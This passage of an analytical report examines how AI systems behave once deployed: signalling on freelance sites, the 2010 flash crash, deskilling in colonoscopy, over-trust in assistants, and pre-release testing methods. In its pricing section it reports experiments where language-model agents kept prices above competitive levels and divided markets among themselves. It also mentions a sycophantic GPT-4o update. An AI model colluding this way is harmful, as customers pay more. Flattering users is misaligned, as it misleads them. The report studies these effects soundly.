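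Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each one fitted the job. A proposal scored higher if, for example, it showed that the worker had read the details and understood the goal. Near-copies of the same worker's other proposals got no credit for fit.

Before ChatGPT, a well-fitted proposal was useful evidence because it took effort. This reasoning follows a 1973 theory by the economist Michael Spence, in which a signal is credible if able people can send it more easily than others. Workers took only about a minute and a half on average from opening the job post to applying. But when the same worker spent longer, the proposal usually scored higher, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

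| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the site's AI tool) |
| Price cut that helped a worker as much as a typical step up in score | 26 dollars | 15 dollars |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of score, among hired workers | 1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

The "typical step" in the table is one standard deviation. Prices averaged about $149 before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took more time tended to score lower. Time spent on a proposal still predicted good work in 2024, but employers could no longer judge that time from the text.

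Old hiring records would have badly misled anyone forecasting how much an AI writing tool would help its users. Before ChatGPT, the highest-scoring proposals won jobs nearly four times as often as the average one, and many of the tool's proposals score in that range. By 2024, the chance of being hired was about the same at every score. Scores varied more than before, but employers gave the differences less weight.

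To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to the data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the market without proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were at a disadvantage when only price and reputation counted. The combined gains of workers and employers fell by just 1%. The simulation is an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still gave some weight to proposals.

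In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of the same tool in a way that reveals the interference. The site gave the tool only to workers on its more expensive memberships, so the researchers could compare 3,853 workers who had access with 14,395 who did not, before and after the launch. Workers were not randomly assigned to the groups, but the comparison resembles a trial. Access made cover letters match the job posts more closely. It also seemed to raise the chance that an employer would contact the worker, by about 0.4 percentage points from 7.4%. Cui and colleagues call this second result only suggestive, because it could disappear if the two groups' chances would have changed slightly differently even without the tool.

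Across the whole market, the link between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Workers who still tailored every letter by hand therefore benefited less from doing so, probably because employers could no longer tell which letters had taken effort. A comparison of workers with and without access cannot detect a loss that both groups share. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that their estimate applies to a market the tool has already changed.

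The evidence that AI caused the market-wide decline is good but not conclusive. It comes from comparing periods, and GPT-4 came out only a month before the tool. ChatGPT may also have written some of the letters counted as written without the tool. But the timing fits, since Galdin and Silbert found that employers began to give proposals less weight soon after ChatGPT's release, and even less after the site added its own tool. Both studies use the same site, so they cannot show whether other labour markets changed as much.

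Employers adapted too. After the launch, the link between a worker's reputation score and whether the worker got a reply grew 22% stronger. Employers who had recently hired on the site cut the weight they gave to tailored letters by about half, while others cut it by just over a quarter. Over the five months that Cui and colleagues followed, the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire and a completed project stayed steady, as did pay. The employers' response was damping, since it kept the loss of one source of information from reducing the number of successful matches.

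### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Employers took weeks to adjust to the new letters, whereas programs in financial markets respond to each other in fractions of a second. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The automated trading program at the centre of this event followed a simple fixed rule and used no machine learning.

The official account of the 2010 flash crash is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff from two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trading.

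At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already unstable, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

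Volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb, because it also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If rapid reselling doubles the volume, the program sells 3,600, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared. If those extra sales cause more reselling, the feedback loop amplifies the program's selling.

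At first, other traders bought what the fund was selling. Some were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to rise.

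The pause did not protect individual shares. Falling prices had triggered many stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price drops to a set level, and there were few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders, who trade very rapidly and hold little for long, responded to price changes during the crash as they had before it. Someone who had studied these traders on the earlier days could have predicted their behaviour correctly without foreseeing the crash. The slower traders who usually buy when others want to sell did change their behaviour.

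The size of the sale mattered more. Over the four days, the combined net holdings of both groups never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. If the fund had tried its program on 750 contracts, the market would probably have absorbed them easily, and the fund would have learned little about selling 100 times as many.

Analysts disagree about how far the fund's program caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never placed orders for immediate sale. Menkveld and Yueshen later found that about half of its orders were for immediate sale. The official account relied partly on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' work, so the two are not independent.

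### AI agents that set prices

Programs that learn can change their own rules in response to each other. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which this kept prices up or reduced competition. Fish and colleagues had AI agents built on language models set prices for a few competing sellers, and the agents arrived, without outside direction, at prices above the competitive level. Lin and colleagues found that such agents divided markets for several goods among themselves.

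A test of one agent against recorded prices could not have revealed either result, because keeping prices high takes at least two sellers that react to each other. A seller that looked only at its own agent's profits might also see nothing wrong, since its customers pay the higher prices.

Interaction between agents does not always have this effect. Trivedi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tonini and Galke in which competition between groups made language-model agents more cooperative. The agents played a repeated game with fixed rules and could recognise their partners, and Trivedi and colleagues point out that cooperation is easier under these conditions. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a market's rules affect what agents learn to do in it, but much weaker evidence about what agents will do in any particular real market.

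### Why a stronger system can do worse

Trivedi and colleagues go further and argue that improving a system on past data can worsen its results in deployment. They call a system "solipsistic" if its designers treat the world as a fixed source of data that will not react. Let $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ be the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that a policy $\pi$ would earn if everyone else behaved as they did in the past, and let $J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$ be the reward it earns once others have responded. The researchers call the difference the "train-test-deploy gap".

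If the policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, it is *self-undermining* when

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}}\cdot\nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}}<0.$$

In words, the small change to the parameters that most improves performance on past data reduces performance in deployment.

Suppose a shop sells 100 items a day at a profit of 4 dollars each, or 400 dollars in total. Past data show that each dollar off the price adds 50 sales a day if rival shops keep their prices. A pricing program therefore cuts the price by one dollar, for a predicted daily profit of $3\times150=450$ dollars. If the rivals make the same cut, sales stay at 100 and the profit falls to $3\times100=300$ dollars.

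Now let the shop cut its price by a small amount $c$, and let the rivals respond with a cut of $mc$. The shop gains $50(c-mc)$ customers, so its profit is $(4-c)(100+50(1-m)c)$. For the first small cut, profit changes at the rate

$$\frac{dJ_{\text{deploy}}}{dc}=100-200m.$$

The 100 is the gain if nobody responds, and $200m$ is the loss caused by the rivals' response. If the rivals match more than half of the cut, the shop loses money by following a strategy that looks profitable in its own records.

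The paper's general result has the same form, and rests on four premises:

1. Other participants respond in the way that is best for them.
2. Their responses change smoothly as the system's parameters change.
3. A change that improves performance on past data would also help in deployment if nobody responded.
4. The responses harm the system's own performance.

The effect of a parameter change is then the sum of a direct part, which is positive by the third premise, and an indirect part, which is negative by the fourth:

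$$\frac{dJ_{\text{deploy}}}{d\theta}=\left.\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial\theta}\right|_{\text{others fixed}}+\sum_j\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial\pi_j}\,\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}.$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the policy of participant $j$. If the others respond strongly enough, the indirect part outweighs the direct part and the policy is self-undermining.

The proof sketch is simple and convincing, but the conclusion relies heavily on the premises. They assume that the responses are harmful, and the conclusion holds only if the responses are also large. The broader argument depends on more capable systems provoking larger responses, which the proposition does not show. Trivedi and colleagues defend that step informally, arguing that the more a system exploits other people's habits, the more reason those people have to change them. This is plausible for pricing and spam, but a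 more capable system can also gain in ways that give nobody a reason to respond. If the shop's program reduces waste in the stockroom, for example, the rivals have nothing to match.

The flash crash, which Trivedi and colleagues cite as an example, supports only part of their case. It shows that programs can together cause harm while each does its own job. But the high-frequency traders did not change their strategy, so the crash is not good evidence that harm comes from others adapting to a more capable system.

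Being self-undermining is also different from harming society. When rivals match the shop's price cut, the shop loses but its customers gain, whereas pricing agents that keep prices high benefit sellers at customers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues therefore define harm to the whole group separately, by comparing *equilibria*, which are patterns of behaviour in which no participant can do better by changing alone. If deployment moves a market from one equilibrium to another, the harm is the total welfare in the first minus that in the second. They do not estimate this harm for any real system.

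Trivedi and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on predicting how others will respond and designing for it, because large deployments create situations with no precedent, people react to predictions about them, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to model. The lack of precedent is a strong reason to distrust forecasts made before release. The point about reactions is weaker, because Perdomo proves that accurate prediction is possible even when people react, as long as the forecaster can observe what they do. Trivedi and colleagues add that even a perfect forecast would not give the people affected a say in the outcome. This argument is about how to make decisions fairly, and it would hold even if the system performed exactly as its tests suggested.

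### How a good test result goes out of date

A test that was accurate at release can become misleading as other people learn how the system behaves. Suppose sellers of used equipment ask 100 dollars for an item, and most buyers pay it, but old records show that sellers accept 80 from anyone who waits. A company builds a buying agent that always waits. The agent saves 20 dollars per purchase when tested on the old records, and it saves the same amount in a small trial.

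Once most buyers use the agent, sellers raise the asking price to 125 dollars and let the agent bargain them down by a fifth. The agent's users now pay 100 dollars, as they did before it existed, and everyone else pays 125, so nobody pays less than before. The benchmark still shows a saving of 20 dollars. A new randomised trial would show a saving of 25 dollars, because the agent's spread has made buying without it more expensive.

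Adding more old negotiations to the benchmark would not help, just as a larger archive of old mail does not show how spammers will respond to a new filter. But the original test would have been nearly right if the sellers had raised their price by only one dollar, so Trivedi and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that test performance "does not predict deployment performance" once others respond.

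A company can retest as conditions change, but its ability to do this depends on who controls the other agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguish three levels of control:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation controls every agent, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims. It can test all of them together again whenever it changes one.
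- **Federated governance.** Several organisations run agents in a shared marketplace under agreed rules. Each can test its own agent, but it needs the others' cooperation to learn how theirs have changed.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet on the public internet with no central authority. A company may not know which agents its own will deal with, so it cannot reproduce them in a test.

The buying agent could face either of the last two situations. The sellers may change their software at any time, and the company would have no reason to doubt its benchmark until it looked at the prices its users paid. Reid and colleagues list evaluating many agents together as one of the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

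### When adaptation corrects the problem

The 1,000 drivers would not put up with a 30-minute trip for long. Suppose the app recommends each morning whichever road was faster the day before. If everyone follows the recommendation, all the drivers take the side road one day and the main road the next, and their trips average 25 minutes. If only a tenth of the drivers on the slower road switch each day, traffic on the side road grows to about 500 cars within a week. It then stays between roughly 470 and 530, and a trip on either road takes about 20 minutes.

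Gradual adaptation removes the harm in this example, but it also removes the benefit, because the trip takes as long as it did before the app. The drivers would save the most time in total if only 250 of them used the side road. That arrangement would not last by itself, because the side road would then take 15 minutes and drivers on the main road would keep switching to it.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition can correct bad behaviour by AI agents in a similar way only under certain conditions. They are replying to some people who expect this correction because users will abandon agents that behave badly and regulators will restrict them. Participants must deal with each other repeatedly, be able to identify each other, and be able to reward good conduct and punish bad. Corrections must also come before too much damage has built up. Freelancer.com meets some of these conditions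 because it shows employers each worker's ratings and past jobs. Few of them hold when an agent is anonymous and can reappear under another name.

Some adaptation is welcome even though it makes old data out of date. Trivedi and colleagues describe car insurers that base prices on a driver's recorded speed and braking. If drivers respond by driving more carefully, the roads will be safer, but the insurer's past claims data will overstate the risk.

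An adjustment that works for a market as a whole can harm some of the people in it. Employers on Freelancer.com coped with less informative letters by relying more on reputation, which newcomers don't have. In Galdin and Silbert's data, workers who had never been hired on the site sent about one in eight applications before ChatGPT and one in five afterwards. Cui and colleagues warn that the effects could be worse for people seeking their first job or applying to college, where the person reading the application may have little else to judge by.

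## When people and organisations come to rely on the system

People who use a reliable system every day gradually check its output less, get less practice at the task it does, and may reorganise their workplace around it. Tests before release rarely show these changes, because they usually compare skilled people who have just received the system with similar people who don't have it. Those assessing the system's safety may then assume that equally skilled people will step in whenever it fails, but after a year of use, people may no longer be able to.

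Suppose a program that inspects factory parts misses 5% of the faulty ones, and a human inspector catches 80% of those it misses. If $m$ is the share the program misses and $c$ the share of those that the inspector catches, the share of faulty parts that get through is

$$m(1-c)=0.05\times0.2=1\%.$$

If the inspector catches only 40% after a year, 3% get through, even though the program's test score hasn't changed. Even a new version that misses half as many faults would let 1.5% through, more than the old version let through at the start.

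The inspector's catch rate can fall for two reasons. One is *loss of skill*, or deskilling, where the inspector has become worse at finding faults even when the program is off. The other is *over-trust*, which researchers often call automation bias, where the inspector could find the fault but accepts the program's wrong answer. Researchers look for loss of skill by taking the program away, and for over-trust by having it give wrong advice.

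### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software marks suspicious growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software switched itself on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many procedures without it. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in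 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without it. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study is observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests a heavier workload, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But that count covers only diagnostic procedures, and it rose mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed time for diagnostic work, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. The suspension also brought in more patients from the waiting list, who may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues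 adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found the drop, but they didn't know the reason for the procedure in over a third of cases.

Chance may also have exaggerated the effect. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest drops, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by luck. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

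*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection, that two secondary measures did not fall significantly. The objection is weak for the number of adenomas found per procedure, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This was about the same proportional drop as in the detection rate, but the result is less certain because the number varies more between patients. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, because the number found per procedure hardly changed.

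Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused without the software. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the longer-term change "skill reallocation". Doctors may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

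### Later studies of the same question

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reported a Norwegian trial of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

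| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group showed a loss. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but the retained gain disappears after adjustment for differences between patients. They were also still learning during their roughly two years in the trial, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Their results also do not rule out a drop of up to about 5 percentage points.

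Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If the effect fades after doctors stop using the software, both results could be right. But the Polish study is the better guide to a sudden failure, because the doctors affected would have been using the software until recently.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years, where doctors worked both with and without the software. They found no decline in performance in the procedures done without it, but doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. In a *Reply to Henry and East* from February 2026, the same group says that studies of deskilling use methods too different to allow a definite conclusion.

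The Polish results also suggest a form of interference. After the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with it and 22.4% without it. A trial run in that period would have shown a gain of 2.9 percentage points from the software, even though the doctors had found adenomas more often before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit in this way.

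A large US study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), avoids this problem by comparing whole facilities. The Veterans Health Administration gave the software to 42 randomly selected facilities, where the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. At 97 facilities where doctors had no such software to rely on, the rate fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. This is strong evidence that the software can help in ordinary practice. It doesn't show how well doctors at the 42 facilities could still work without the software, and Dominitz and colleagues call the question of deskilling "undetermined".

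### Solving problems alone after using AI

Outside medicine, researchers can randomly choose who uses AI and then take it away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments of this kind, with 1,222 people in total. In the largest, everyone took a short pretest and then worked through 11 fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that had access to the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried the same three problems alone. Those who had used the assistant solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the others. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, the gap was wider, at 76% against 89%.

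Most people who had the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost as many as the people who never had the assistant. This comparison is less reliable than the main result, because people chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

The experiment doesn't show that AI erodes a skill someone already has. People without the assistant had just practised on 11 problems, while many of those with it had not, so the gap may reflect missed practice. Effort may matter too, since nobody earned more for a correct answer and skipping a problem carried no penalty. People had the assistant for only 10 to 15 minutes and were tested immediately afterwards, so Liu and colleagues cannot tell whether the effect would grow with months of use or disappear by the next day.

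Results from other experiments differ in the direction of the effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Shen and Tamkin, in which software engineers who learned a new code library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In another, by Contractor and Reyes, people who had used an assistant did better on an unaided test, and most of the gain remained a week later. In both, people who used AI to understand the material did better than those who had it do the work. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign of harm when participants answered follow-up questions without AI.

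A person's results with a tool are a poor measure of how well they will do the work if the tool becomes unavailable. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help scored higher while they had it than they did afterwards. Once the AI was removed, they solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. The AI may not have caused that difference, because weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. But a manager who judged the people who asked for help by their assisted scores would still have expected too much of them.

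### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested over-trust in conversation. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each, and could then change their answers. The assistant consistently argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

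When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, but the difference was not reliable. Trust tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

These percentages do not estimate how often people over-trust AI in daily life. Jones and colleagues chose hard two-choice questions, on which students in an earlier check scored only 47%, about the same as guessing. They also instructed the assistant to argue for wrong answers, which assistants are not normally told to do. The effect of feedback is more informative, because it suggests that repeated use does not correct people's trust unless they find out whether the advice was right. In many jobs they don't find out; a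 doctor, for example, may never learn that they missed a small adenoma.

Feedback alone may not stop people from relying on faulty AI advice. In an experiment by Shaw and Nave, described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, cash bonuses and instant feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty AI advice from 20% to 42%, so they still accepted most of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

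People can also trust a tool too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public did an identification task with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Training that only makes people more suspicious could therefore lead them to ignore correct advice.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can depend on an untested assumption about the fallback. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) followed fixed rules and used no AI. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too steep. The plane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS acted on only one, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and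 an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

Shepardson (2019) reported for Reuters that Boeing's safety assessments had assumed "immediate and appropriate" action by the pilots if MCAS activated by mistake. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crews had not responded as assumed. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the pilots faced multiple alarms and alerts at the same time, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The faulty sensor that made the pilots' action necessary had also set off some of these alarms and alerts, which made their job harder.

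Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sensor fails on one flight in 100,000 and that pilots in a quiet simulator handle the unwanted nose-down push 99% of the time. If they crash in the other 1% of cases, that gives one crash in 10 million flights. If pilots handle it only 70% of the time when the alarms are sounding, the risk is 30 times as high. The risk estimate should therefore be based on how well people respond under the conditions of a real failure.

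The NTSB criticised the assumptions and deliberately did not analyse the pilots' actions. It also faulted guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, for not adequately accounting for the conditions pilots would face. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light and planned to play down the system. From the start, the fallback was weaker than assumed, so this is not a case of skill fading through use.

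Boeing's redesigned MCAS relies less on the pilots. It now compares both sensors, cannot operate if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and can normally activate only once.

### When an AI service goes down

A workplace can come to depend on a tool even if its staff keep their skills. Suppose a hospital needs 40 radiotherapy plans a day. A planner can make four a day by hand, so the hospital employs ten planners. With AI, each can make ten, and the hospital keeps only four planners. If the AI service goes down for a day, the four make 16 plans and 24 patients wait. The next day the team can again make 40 plans, but that only covers that day's patients, so the backlog stays until someone works overtime. A test of individual planners before release would have measured both speeds correctly without revealing the hospital's later dependence on the AI or the backlog an outage would cause.

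*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a year-long study of a real planning tool for radiotherapy. About six months in, staff noticed that they had become worse at planning by hand and at checking quality. Some deferred to the AI even when their experience suggested otherwise. The AI performed well throughout, so its results did not reveal the decline in staff skills. The evidence comes from the staff's accounts and an informal exercise, so it shows how dependence can develop but not how much skill they lost.

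Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much work people lost in the AI service outages of 2025 and 2026. The length of an outage or the number of complaints doesn't show how much work was lost, because some people switch to another service, do other tasks or catch up later. A useful study would compare the output of teams that used the failed service with that of similar teams on another provider, during the outage and in the following days.

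The closest measured case is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian developers' work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the same research, which used data from 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Without ChatGPT, experienced developers were slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging, while less experienced ones produced more and better work.

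The ban was short, some developers may have bypassed it, and others may not have been using ChatGPT. It also came only months after ChatGPT's release, before many teams could have reorganised their work around it. The result is evidence against large losses at that time, but it is weak evidence about how a ban would affect a company that has since cut staff or handed whole tasks to AI agents.

### When reliance is worth its cost

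A tool can be worth using even if people lose some ability by relying on it. In GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, Dominitz compares the software with blind-spot indicators and reversing cameras in cars. Drivers may become worse at driving without these devices, but the devices may prevent many accidents. In the factory example, if the inspector alone would miss 10% of faulty parts, the inspector and the system together are still a large improvement if they miss only 3%.

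Let $d_0$ be the detection rate before the tool arrived, $d_1$ the rate with it, and $d_2$ the rate without it once people have come to rely on it. If the tool is unavailable for a share $u$ of cases, the average rate is $(1-u)d_1+u\,d_2$. When $d_1$ is higher than both other rates, this beats never having had the tool as long as

$$u<\frac{d_1-d_0}{d_1-d_2}.$$

Combining the American gain of 4.2 percentage points with the Polish drop of 6 gives $4.2/10.2$, so the software would have to be missing from about 41% of procedures before reliance did more harm than good. In the Polish data alone, however, the doctors did worse even with the software than they had before it was introduced, so there would be a net loss even if it were always available. The American study gives the better estimate of the benefit because it is far larger and randomised, but it has no figure for $d_2$, and using the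 Polish one is a guess.

As with Waymo's stoppages, the average doesn't show whether the failures are scattered or come all at once. It also matters which cases are affected. Dominitz asks whether doctors who train with the software will learn to look for its green boxes instead of polyps. If so, they could miss dangerous growths that the software doesn't mark, even when it is working normally.

To judge whether reliance is worth it, a hospital would need to measure doctors' unaided detection before the software arrives and again after months of use, and compare the results with those of doctors who have never had it. It would also need to know how often doctors using the software catch what it misses, how often and for how long it is unavailable, and whether patients get fewer cancers. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately. The comparison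 is becoming harder because the Veterans Health Administration has decided to buy the software for all its facilities, so doctors who train there from now on may have no record of working without it.

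## Which tests and release methods can detect or contain these effects

A hospital that wants to know how well its doctors perform without the colonoscopy software has to measure them before they come to depend on it. Other effects of coupling also go unnoticed unless someone plans a test for them. The test has to let the effect happen and then compare the result with what would have happened without it.

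### Closed-loop simulation

A closed-loop simulation computes the consequences of each action and feeds them back to the system, so engineers can find compounding errors before anyone is at risk. They can also run thousands of copies of the system together and simulate a power cut across half a city, which would be impractical on real streets.

Simulation results are only as accurate as the simulated reactions. Braking distances follow known physics, and a queue of requests for help depends on a few numbers that a company can measure. People's reactions are harder to simulate. For example, Semsar and colleagues' policing simulation left out the deterrence that Jabri measured on real streets.

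A wrong guess about reactions can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier pricing example, a small price cut changes the shop's profit at a rate of $100-200m$, where $m$ is the share of the cut that rivals match. If the simulated rivals match 30%, the rate is +40 and the cut looks profitable, but if the real rivals match 70%, the rate is −40 and the cut lowers profit. An engineer who doesn't know $m$ can run the simulation for many values and find that the answer changes at one half. To decide whether to cut its price, the shop then has to find out whether its rivals would match more than half of the cut.

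### Silent deployment

In a *silent deployment*, the system runs on live inputs and engineers log its outputs, but nobody acts on them. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) used this method to test 12 models at Stanford Health Care. Each model predicts whether a laboratory result, such as a patient's sodium level, will fall outside the normal range. A hospital could use these predictions to discourage tests whose results are easy to guess.

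The team developed the models on records from 2015 to 2021. Between January 11 and February 15, 2023, the models made a prediction each time a clinician signed an order for one of the tests, and the team later compared the predictions with the results. All 12 models had a lower AUC than on past records, by an average of just under 0.05.

| Result predicted | AUC on past records | AUC in silent deployment |
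|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Creatinine | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Hemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The calcium drop could be chance, but the sodium drop is too large to be. Corbin and colleagues suggest three possible causes. The data may have changed since 2021, the live system may have lacked information that seemed to be available in the research archive, and the conversion between the two sets of records was imperfect. As an example of the second cause, an archive might list a blood result under the time a nurse took the sample, although doctors could not see it until two hours later. A model tested on the archive could then use the result before a live model would have it. The study doesn't separate the three causes, but it shows that the check can be cheap. Cloud computing for all five weeks cost less than $300, not counting staff.

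None of the drop can come from feedback, because no clinician saw a prediction. A silent deployment estimates $R_0$ (defined in the opening section), the loss in the real setting when the system's presence changes nothing. The induced shift is zero during the test, even if it becomes large after release.

It could become large with these models. For example, a model might be confident about 60 of 100 orders and get 57 of them right. If it gets 28 of the other 40 right, it scores 85% in the silent deployment. After release, doctors take its advice and skip the 60 predictable tests. Because no results arrive for those, the model's measured accuracy falls to 70%, although the model hasn't changed. Corbin and colleagues' remedy is to hide the software's predictions in a random share of cases. Doctors then order those tests as before, and statisticians can give the results extra weight to represent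 the missing ones.

### Staged release

Developers often release a system to 1% of users, watch for faults, and then expand in steps to everyone. This works well for faults that appear quickly and affect users one at a time. If 3,000 independent uses pass without a serious fault, the fault rate is probably below one in 1,000, because a higher rate would have produced a fault more than 95% of the time.

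A small early stage of a release can't reveal an effect that depends on scale. The navigation app, for example, helped when ten drivers used it but delayed them when a thousand did. Short stages miss slow effects. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update reached all users the day after its release began, which left little time to notice a change in the tone of its advice. The stages also have to be isolated from each other, and those of Cloudflare's database change were not.

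### Randomising whole cities, clinics or periods

The trial of the navigation app misled the company because the guided and unguided drivers shared roads. A *cluster trial* avoids this by assigning whole groups at random. If every driver in ten cities gets the app and nobody in ten similar cities does, trips take 30 minutes in the first ten and 20 in the others. The company learns that the app lengthens trips before releasing it to the rest of the country.

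A cluster trial is less precise than one that randomises individuals, because people in the same city or clinic tend to have similar results. With $m$ people in each cluster and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results of any two of them, the trial needs

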